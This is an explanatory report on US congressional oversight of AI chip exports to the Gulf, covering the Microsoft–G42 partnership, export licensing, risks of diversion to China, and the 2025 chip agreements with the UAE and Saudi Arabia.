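# The House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Microsoft–G42 Deal and AI Chip Exports to the Gulf

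## What the committee oversees, who the Gulf buyers are, and how chips could reach China

The Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives writes and oversees export-control law, the rules on what American companies may sell abroad and to whom. Those rules cover the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and the US government uses them to keep the best chips from China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want very large numbers of these chips. Both also do extensive business with China, and since 2024 committee members have asked whether chips or AI models sent to the Gulf could end up serving Chinese companies or the Chinese military. Most of their questions have been about Microsoft's 2024 partnership with the Abu Dhabi company G42, the chip agreements that the Trump administration made with both Gulf governments in May 2025, and a July 2026 rule that eased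 controls on the UAE.

### How an AI chip gets its licence

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. Whether a chip needs one depends partly on its destination. In early 2025 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, along with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and advanced AI chips bound for those countries needed a licence.

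The exporter's licence application describes the chips, their intended use and every party to the sale. *Part 750*, the federal regulation on licence applications, gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back, or refer it to other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. BIS weighs the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. It can also order a pre-licence check, in which US officials try to confirm that the buyer is what it claims to be. Departments that receive a referral have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, not counting time spent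 on pre-licence checks or on negotiating conditions with the applicant.

For exports to the Gulf, the licence conditions matter most. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can add further terms. In early 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS published *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report for which four American researchers studied G42's data centres. G42 showed them a list of licence requirements that included inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to tell BIS about breaches. A false statement in the application voids the licence, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. Revocation does not return chips already installed in Abu Dhabi, but a buyer that wants more chips later has reason to fear it.

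Licensing practice has drifted from the regulation. According to a 2026 Bloomberg investigation, published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas earlier heads of the bureau rarely got involved in individual cases. Approvals were taking several months, and BIS had lost 19% of its staff since 2024, though a person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that the tighter control had caused a backlog. A former Commerce official who praised Kessler's approach described the terms for Saudi Arabia and the UAE as confidential and set case by case. They may well be strict, but outsiders cannot check. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's data systems do not give even the departments that review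 licences easy access to all the relevant information on the parties to a sale, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

### What the committee can do about a licence

The committee's remit includes the law on "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products, such as AI chips, that also have military uses. Its South and Central Asia Subcommittee does much of this work. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee held a hearing on BIS's budget in June 2025, titled "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (*Subcommittee Hearing Notice*, 2025), and further export-control hearings in November 2025 and February 2026.

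Hearings put officials on the record, but under the committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025), each member normally gets five minutes with a witness, including the witness's answers. The committee can also issue subpoenas, but authorising one requires more members than the one-third quorum that suffices for most business. A letter is easier because any member can sign one, as the committee's chairman did in July 2024 over the Microsoft–G42 deal, but officials don't have to comply with it.

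The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the committee a firmer power, which is access to export licensing information. In the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, information that the government obtains under the export regulations, expressly including licence applications, "shall be made available" to the congressional committee of appropriate jurisdiction. The committee can therefore find out what an exporter asked for, but it cannot use this power to stop the export. To do that, it would have to draft a bill and get it through the House and the Senate, and then either the President would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

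Arms sales, which the committee also oversees, work differently. The President must formally notify Congress of major sales before they go ahead, and members can then introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales*. In May 2025 the State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's ranking member, responded with resolutions to block arms sales to the country. That same week the administration reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but Meeks had no equivalent resolution to file against the chip exports.

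This contrast has limits, because Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2020), an earlier edition of the same report, explains that Congress has to pass the measure and then be able to override the veto that would presumably follow. The arms-sale procedure mainly gives members notice, with a buyer, a value and a date by which to object. Part 750 provides for advance notice to Congress only in listed cases, chiefly sensitive goods bound for Iran, North Korea or Syria, and a chip licence for Abu Dhabi is not among them. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a particular shipment if it learned of the shipment in time. The AI Overwatch Act, a later bill, borrows from the arms-sale model for this reason.

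The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or Select Committee on China, has been just as active on the Gulf and is easy to confuse with the Foreign Affairs Committee. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but has no legislative authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Its proposals have to go through committees that have that authority, as its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, acknowledged in Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024), an article on the handover that April from the Select Committee's first chairman, Mike Gallagher, to John Moolenaar. So although the Select Committee did the early investigating of G42, the power to change the law lay with the Foreign Affairs Committee.

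### G42, Humain and the Chinese connection

G42 is Abu Dhabi's national champion in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it. At the start of 2024, its main investors were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion that April. Middle East Eye calls G42 state-owned, which reflects who controls it but omits its American shareholders. G42 also owns 60% of Khazna, the firm that builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

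Humain, G42's Saudi rival, has a much shorter history to examine because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched it in May 2025. CSIS reported growing Saudi ties with Chinese AI companies, including joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and a $400 million investment in the start-up Zhipu AI, but that evidence is about Saudi Arabia as a whole and predates Humain. The public debate about Chinese ties has focused overwhelmingly on G42.

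On 3 January 2024, Gallagher set out the case against G42 in a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. He asked Commerce to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations that need government permission to receive American technology. If Commerce decided against listing any of them, he wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February.

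Much of the letter concerned G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Gallagher wrote that Xiao ran or had ties to "an expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. Xiao had held a leadership post at Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, which Gallagher described as a spyware maker affiliated with G42. Pegasus had a subsidiary in Beijing with Xiao as executive director. The Wire China, a business publication, reported that the subsidiary dated from 2015 and that Pegasus signed an agreement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2017, but it could not establish what the subsidiary did. Gallagher also accused G42 of maintaining active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries already on the Entity List. He worried that Huawei, which could not buy American chips, might get to use them through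 a partner that could.

The letter gives fairly strong evidence of who worked with whom, and other reporting supports parts of it. Its evidence of diversion, the passing of controlled technology to someone Washington did not approve, is much weaker. Gallagher attributed some claims only to documents his committee had reviewed. He argued that American hardware and software were at "significant risk" of reaching G42's Chinese affiliates, but he gave no example of a chip that had done so.

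G42 replied within about a week. AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) reported that the company categorically denied the allegations about its "supposed connections" to the Chinese government and military. G42 argued that its partnerships with some Chinese companies were standard practice for a global technology firm, and that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with American partners and avoid Chinese ones in advanced technology.

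G42 announced only in December 2023 that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, as Fortune (2023) reported, and a senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. This is compatible with the earlier date G42 gives for its alignment with the United States, since a strategy can take a year or two to carry out. But for part of the time it says it was aligning, G42 owned Chinese technology shares and had Chinese hardware suppliers.

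G42's claim that it removed the hardware has better support than most of its other claims. G42 told the researchers that it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, though one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had watched workers remove the equipment. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it had a deal to protect, but its account does give the claim a second source.

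The sale of the shares looks less convincing. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. CSIS reasonably judged this to be more of a reorganisation than a true divestment. Its study also found it odd that Beijing made no public complaint, since it has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, and speculated that the two governments might have a quiet understanding. More concretely, the study noted that another Emirati company, the state-owned telecoms operator e&, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks, including data centres. At the time, e& owned the other 40% of Khazna. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation behind the study but did not fund the research, and these findings are unfavourable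 to the UAE.

### Resale, remote access and leaked models

Gallagher's worry covers several different ways China could benefit from chips in the Gulf, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

The simplest route is physical resale, in which someone in the Gulf ships the chips on to China. To prevent this, the licence ties the chips to a named user, and inspections and records let BIS check that they are still there. Smuggling of this kind happens elsewhere. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the committee, Kessler (2026) cited an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. In February, Huizenga gave his subcommittee a longer list, which the committee published as *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). It included a Reuters report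 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

Neither man cited a Gulf case, and no case made public so far shows AI chips licensed for the UAE or Saudi Arabia being resold to China. That is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for such cases. Kessler told the committee that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and more leads than its staff could handle. He was asking for more money at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but 25 is a small number for the entire world. However, chips are presumably harder to divert from a large data centre managed by Microsoft than from a reseller's warehouse.

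With remote access, a Chinese company can use the chips without smuggling them. The company, or a front for it, rents time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet and trains its model there. Counting the servers would not reveal this, because none would be missing. It helps to check the identity of whoever rents the computing power and to monitor for the heavy, sustained use that suggests someone is training a large model. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it vets customers closely, especially those who train the most advanced models, but the researchers doubted that existing security frameworks were adequate. There is no public case of a Chinese user getting forbidden access to chips in a Gulf data centre either. That absence is weaker evidence than it is for resale, because a customer hiding behind a front company leaves much less to find.

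AI models could also be stolen, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, has the model. To serve customers from a data centre in the Gulf, an American company may need to keep a copy of the weights there, protected by encryption, vetted staff and computer security. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, where the operators said they had adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security catalogue. To the researchers, this looked like normal commercial practice, although they could not verify all of it. They worried that such practice is designed to stop criminals rather than foreign intelligence services. They cited an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights takes far better security than AI companies or cloud providers achieve anywhere,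 including in the United States. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights from a Gulf site.

Know-how is the only area in which G42 faces a direct public allegation. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, two of whom said the technology included software, according to Middle East Eye. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, called G42's involvement unconfirmed but still wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

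If the report is right, it is more serious than anything in Gallagher's letter, because it describes a transfer that took place and improved a weapon. It concerns missile software, not AI chips or model weights, and relies on intelligence from 2022, before G42 sold its Chinese shares and scrapped its Huawei equipment. Locked server halls and customer checks would not have prevented such a transfer. The relevant safeguard is a limit on what G42 itself may share and with whom. Enforcing that limit depends largely on intelligence that the committee sees only if the executive branch agrees to brief it.

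## The Microsoft–G42 deal and McCaul's requests for briefings in 2024

On 15 April, a little over three months after Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers in the region.

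The deal included an unusual contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which covers security, export controls and the responsible use of AI. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42. They wrote it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and it requires each company to give security assurances to its own government.

### What each phase allowed

In Phase I, Microsoft limited the sensitive technology that G42 could receive. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the New York Times that the deal did not authorise any transfer to G42 of AI models or the processors used to develop AI applications, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024).

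Phase II worried Congress because it could involve sending restricted chips and model weights abroad. Smith described it in a May 2024 interview for Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. He gave no firm timetable, and the Commerce Department would have to approve it. Microsoft executives said the companies might also want to take the technology to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt. The two companies announced a joint project in Kenya that same week.

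### The safeguards Microsoft described

Microsoft told Reuters that G42 would follow a "know your customer" rule, which meant establishing who was using Microsoft's technology, and would not let Chinese firms use that technology to train AI models. Both promises address remote access. US regulators had proposed a similar customer-checking rule for cloud companies but had not yet adopted it, so on this point the contract required more than the law did.

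Microsoft was considering, among other options, a "vault within a vault" to protect the chips and the weights, meaning a physically separate part of the data centre with tight limits on who could enter. Smith said many details of the deal, including how to protect the weights, had yet to be worked out.

If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on courts in the UAE, where G42's chairman is the president's brother, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries. These penalties are a real commercial deterrent, but as Microsoft described the agreement, the power to punish G42 belonged to Microsoft, which had just become a G42 shareholder with a seat on its board. Microsoft would have to discover the breach and then choose to pursue its own partner. A fine would also not recover model weights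 that someone had already copied.

### Where the safeguards fell short

Outsiders could not judge most of this because the companies had not published the terms. The US and UAE governments also had no agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, so the US had no promise from the UAE to rely on if the contract failed. Smith called the provisions for Raimondo's approval "informal", though he said that with her, "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something." Even if he was right about Raimondo, she would be in office for only eight more months.

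Phase II covered both advanced chips and AI model weights. Microsoft needed an export licence to send the chips to the UAE, so BIS could refuse it or attach conditions. No regulation restricted the export of AI models, so for the weights the government was relying on the companies' contract and on Microsoft's wish to stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary.

The weights were also harder to protect. A company can encrypt them in storage, but Reuters reported that there was no way to keep them encrypted while a model was running. Someone with deep enough access to the running machines might therefore be able to copy them. Smith thought the promising technical fixes were at least a year away, which helps explain why Microsoft was considering physical barriers.

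### McCaul's complaint and the ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the committee, told Reuters in the same article that "Congress still has not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch" about the agreement. He also doubted that the right protections against Chinese espionage were in place. Microsoft, however, had been talking to Congress, and McCaul later described those conversations as productive.

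That week the committee also addressed the lack of a rule on AI models, approving McCaul's ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require licences for exports of certain AI systems and control what Americans do with such systems abroad. For example, BIS could have required leading American AI labs to carry out security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military.

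In its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the bill was needed because an American company could, for example, sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence. The committee believed that BIS had no clear legal authority to stop such a sale.

The bill would have affected the G42 deal only if BIS had used its new power to write a rule covering Abu Dhabi, which the bill did not require. The committee's case for the bill was about China, not partners such as the UAE. Such a rule would have bound G42, since Microsoft said the contract required G42 to follow US regulations as they changed. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

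### The letter of 10 July

McCaul then put his requests in writing. He and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee on China, sent a letter to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published it. The letter made several requests, some much more precise than others.

McCaul and Moolenaar's most specific request was for an assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. They wanted it to examine the ties of G42 and its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese military and the rest of the Chinese state. They also asked for a judgment of the risk that the partnership would pass American technology to China, directly or indirectly, and expressly included research and engineering advances as well as hardware. Such an assessment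 could have tested Gallagher's allegations against intelligence that his committee may not have had.

They asked to see the results before "any technology, services, or research" went to G42 or its affiliates. This request was broader than a hold on Phase II. Phase I already provided for G42 to move its systems onto Microsoft's cloud, so the request, taken literally, would have delayed ordinary cloud services too.

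Separately, they asked officials to brief both committees on the intelligence about the deal and the safeguards for American technology before approving the move to Phase II. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), called this a request for a classified briefing.

The two chairmen wrote that Phase II would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than Phase I, but they did not name any. They could have asked, for example, for inspections by US officials or a ban on storing model weights in the UAE until encryption improved. Without a list, the administration could tighten almost anything and say it had met the request.

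Finally, they wanted a general framework for deciding whether, when, how and with whom the United States shares AI chips and model weights, and they wanted Congress to help write it. This was perhaps their most ambitious request, since it covered every future deal of this type. It was also the hardest for Sullivan to grant in a reply, because a lasting framework would probably need legislation like the ENFORCE Act.

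McCaul and Moolenaar supported the administration's efforts to work "hand in glove" with American companies like Microsoft, and did not ask it to cancel the deal. In its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further and allowed that the partnership "could be very positive for America". The committee wanted the government to let the deal go ahead only after Congress and the executive branch had examined it properly.

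Part of the letter's case was poorly supported. The chairmen wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to organisations working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but they named none of those organisations. They also wrote that the UAE's president and Xi Jinping had discussed AI cooperation "earlier this month", though the Chinese state news report in their footnote dates from 30 May. The talks did happen, so the error is minor, but a president discussing AI in Beijing is weak evidence of what G42 would do with Microsoft's chips.

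The letter also carried little force. Unlike Gallagher's January letter, it set no deadline. McCaul also did not use it to invoke the committee's right to see licence applications, which would at least have shown what, if anything, Microsoft had applied to export.

### The case for the deal

The White House had been defending the partnership before the letter arrived. On 24 June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the partnership was a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). He argued that the United States wants trustworthy digital infrastructure in countries where it has a strong military or economic presence. He also argued that Gulf governments were determined to get advanced AI, and that it was better for them to get it from Microsoft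 than from Huawei.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made a similar argument in Congress. The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* quoted him saying that Congress "should welcome countries who choose to align themselves with the United States". He regarded the UAE as a strategic ally and a moderating force in the Middle East. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, disagreed and accused Raimondo's department of not adequately protecting advanced technology.

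Chhabra and Torres reasonably argued that if G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and then got nothing from Washington, other countries would have little reason to follow it. But removing Huawei's equipment does not show whether G42 would keep American technology to itself afterwards. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, which suggests that the administration was also divided.

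In response to the letter, a National Security Council spokesperson told Bloomberg that the administration had been in "regular dialogue" with members of Congress and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing it, including with McCaul. This is compatible with McCaul's complaint, since regular conversations may not include a comprehensive briefing. The spokesperson did not promise the intelligence assessment or the briefing before Phase II that the letter had requested. Microsoft said US national security would remain a principal priority, and the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, pointed to "substantial progress" in protecting critical technologies.

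### The cancelled meetings in Abu Dhabi

Within days, the letter had caused trouble for the Select Committee's staff. Republican and Democratic staffers were due to visit the Gulf on 16–19 July to discuss exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and had planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials. A committee spokesperson, speaking anonymously, told Alper at Reuters that Al Otaiba "personally intervened" to stop those meetings and cited the letter to Sullivan as his reason.

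The UAE embassy blamed a miscommunication. It said it had learned of the visit only shortly before the staffers were due to arrive, and that it had met many of the committee's members and staff in recent months. This explanation may be partly right, but the embassy did not deny, in the statement Alper quoted, that the ambassador had stepped in. The only account of his reasons came from the committee's side, which had an interest in making the refusal look suspicious.

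Saudi officials did meet the delegation, and the spokesperson described them as "very eager" to address American concerns so that they could import advanced chips. The UAE wanted the same chips, but after its refusal the spokesperson said that the committee had even more concerns about the deal. The episode also showed that congressional staff could not inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the Emiratis let them in.

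### The licences that followed

BIS approved a chip licence anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that December that the US government had cleared advanced AI chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. One source dated the approval to September, about two months after the letter. Neither Axios nor Microsoft's later public account of its licences mentions whether the National Intelligence Council produced its assessment or whether the committees received their briefing first. Officials could have given a classified briefing without announcing it, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

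The sources told Axios that the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and anyone on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions. They said the restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered in China, and that the licence also prohibited using the facility to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

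The ban on training resembled the promise Microsoft had described in May, but it had more force. G42's promise was contractual, and Microsoft could enforce it in London. The ban is a licence condition that binds Microsoft under US law, though it still depends on Microsoft spotting customers that are fronts for Chinese companies.

There is no direct evidence that the July letter led to these conditions, though they came soon after it and concern the same danger. In May, Microsoft had already announced a bar on Chinese firms training models, and Bloomberg reported in July that officials had been holding up Gulf chip licences for months while they worked out a strategy for the region. Conditions of this kind could well have emerged without McCaul.

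The evidence that Congress influenced the companies' contract is better, although it comes from Microsoft. In a November 2025 statement, Microsoft said it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the assurance agreement, and changed the text in response. It did not identify the changes or who suggested them. Microsoft says the agreement dates from April 2024, so this consultation came before the July letter.

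The same statement gives Microsoft's figures for its chips in the UAE. Under Biden-era licences, the company had built up computing power there equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, using a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much more advanced GB300s. Together these make 81,900, nearly four times the earlier total.

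Both figures measure computing power in A100 equivalents, not physical chips. One GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so the second licence covers far fewer than 60,400 chips. The new chips had not yet left for the UAE at the time of the announcement, but Smith expected them to ship "in a matter of months", according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*. He was relieved to have the licences and told Semafor that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the country (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025).

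Microsoft described the safeguards behind the 2025 licences as "updated and stringent" but did not list them, so the public knows less about the conditions on the larger shipment than on the smaller one. Microsoft also said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so at least some advanced model weights are presumably now in the country. The transfer of weights was the half of Phase II that no export rule covered in 2024.

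Microsoft has continued to expand in the Gulf. In September 2026 a senior executive said the company planned to invest more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030 (Geo News, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* that about $2 billion of that was new money. These sums cover four countries and more than chips, so they do not measure Microsoft's current computing power in the UAE.

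All the licensed chips in Microsoft's 2025 figures were for data centres that Microsoft runs itself. McCaul and Moolenaar had feared a broader arrangement, in which G42 would receive the technology directly. G42 also wanted its own chips, and in November 2025 Smith told Semafor that G42 was still waiting for its licences.

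## The May 2025 chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

G42's chances of getting its own chips improved sharply in May 2025. In one week, the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to the Gulf, and President Trump announced AI agreements in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. The agreements promised very large exports, but the buyers still needed licences, and G42 waited another six months for one.

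### The end of the AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. American companies could sell AI chips freely to 18 close partners, and up to a cap to most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They could not sell them to countries such as China and Russia.

On 13 May, two days before the AI diffusion rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department began to rescind it. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement later. Nvidia and Microsoft had lobbied hard against the rule. Some people outside the industry also thought it unworkable. Matt Mittelsteadt of the libertarian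 Cato Institute, for example, argued in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025) that the agencies lacked the resources to run it.

Gulf buyers still needed licences because the older requirement stayed in force, so any Gulf deal would in effect need the Commerce Department's approval. But with the caps gone, no published limit remained on how much BIS could approve. BIS also issued guidance that same week, which a Commerce official said was meant to stop adversaries from using workarounds to get American chips, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

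### What Trump announced and what BIS licensed

In Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to Humain for a planned 500-megawatt data centre. The think tank CEPA estimates that 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need five gigawatts of power, or about two kilowatts each. At that rate, 18,000 chips would use only roughly 7% of the site's planned power. Nvidia's rival AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain said they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone".

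The US and UAE governments signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May tied to a five-gigawatt AI campus, which G42 would build and run with several American companies. According to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. The White House said the UAE had also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

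The White House and the Commerce Department did not mention extra chips in their statements. The best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year, came from two unnamed sources who told Reuters that the governments had a preliminary agreement running at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that, under the draft, G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. Bloomberg's sources gave the same annual total but warned that the terms could still change, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Over three years, the total would be 1.5 million chips, 300,000 of them for G42.

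Licences came more slowly and in much smaller amounts. After Microsoft's September licence, the administration approved further exports to the UAE in October, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The UAE had first agreed to make reciprocal investments in the United States.

G42 and Humain got their approvals on 19 November (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). For Humain, this was nearly double the 18,000 chips announced in May. For G42, it was 35% of its reported share for one year and about 12% of that reported through 2027.

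These percentages are rough because the reported quota counts chips, while the November approvals are set in computing power. If Nvidia's later chips are twice as powerful, a quota of 100,000 chips will allow twice the computing power, while a limit set in GB300 equivalents will not change. For this reason, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) advised the administration, in a June letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to write its agreements in terms of computing power. The November approvals did so, though no public evidence shows that the letter was the cause.

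The Commerce Department said both companies would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not list them. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were not yet settled when it announced the approvals.

### What committee members said in May

The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, seems to have made no public statement about the Gulf agreements that week. Neither does McCaul, whom Mast had succeeded in January. McCaul's silence is more surprising because ten months earlier he had wanted an intelligence assessment before any technology went to G42, even though Microsoft would keep control of the chips in that deal. Now G42 was reportedly going to buy 100,000 chips a year for itself. Either man may have raised concerns in private.

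Huizenga acted on chip smuggling but did not publicly connect it to the Gulf. On 15 May, the day of the Abu Dhabi agreement, he introduced the Chip Security Act. According to his office's *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, the bill would require advanced chips to be able to identify their location before export, and exporters to report credible information about diversion. Huizenga spoke of keeping chips from "bad actors" and did not mention the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), however, discussed the bill alongside Trump's deals.

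The Chip Security Act would still matter for the Gulf because a location check could reveal that someone had moved a server out of Abu Dhabi, though not that a Chinese customer was renting it from abroad. The committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

Meeks opposed weapons exports to the UAE that week. He and Sara Jacobs, the ranking member of the Africa Subcommittee, introduced their resolutions on 15 May because the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. They accused the group of genocide. They also objected that the administration had gone ahead despite a hold Meeks had placed on such sales, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks, Jacobs Introduce Joint Resolutions*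 (2025). They did not mention chips in their joint statement.

The loudest objections came from members of other committees. On 16 May five Democratic senators joined Krishnamoorthi and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, in a statement published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025). They wrote that Trump had offered the chips "without credible security assurances" and that G42 had a well-documented history of cooperation with China. They would have accepted sales to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and with credible security standards.

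Moolenaar, a Republican, was nearly as worried. He wrote on X that "we need safeguards in place before more agreements move forward", and recalled that he had raised concerns about G42 the year before. His Select Committee's June letter was much more specific than the one he and McCaul had sent Sullivan. Its proposals included banning Chinese-made chips and equipment from advanced AI data centres that use American technology, and barring Chinese companies and nationals from using those centres in person or remotely.

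### Kessler's answer to the subcommittee

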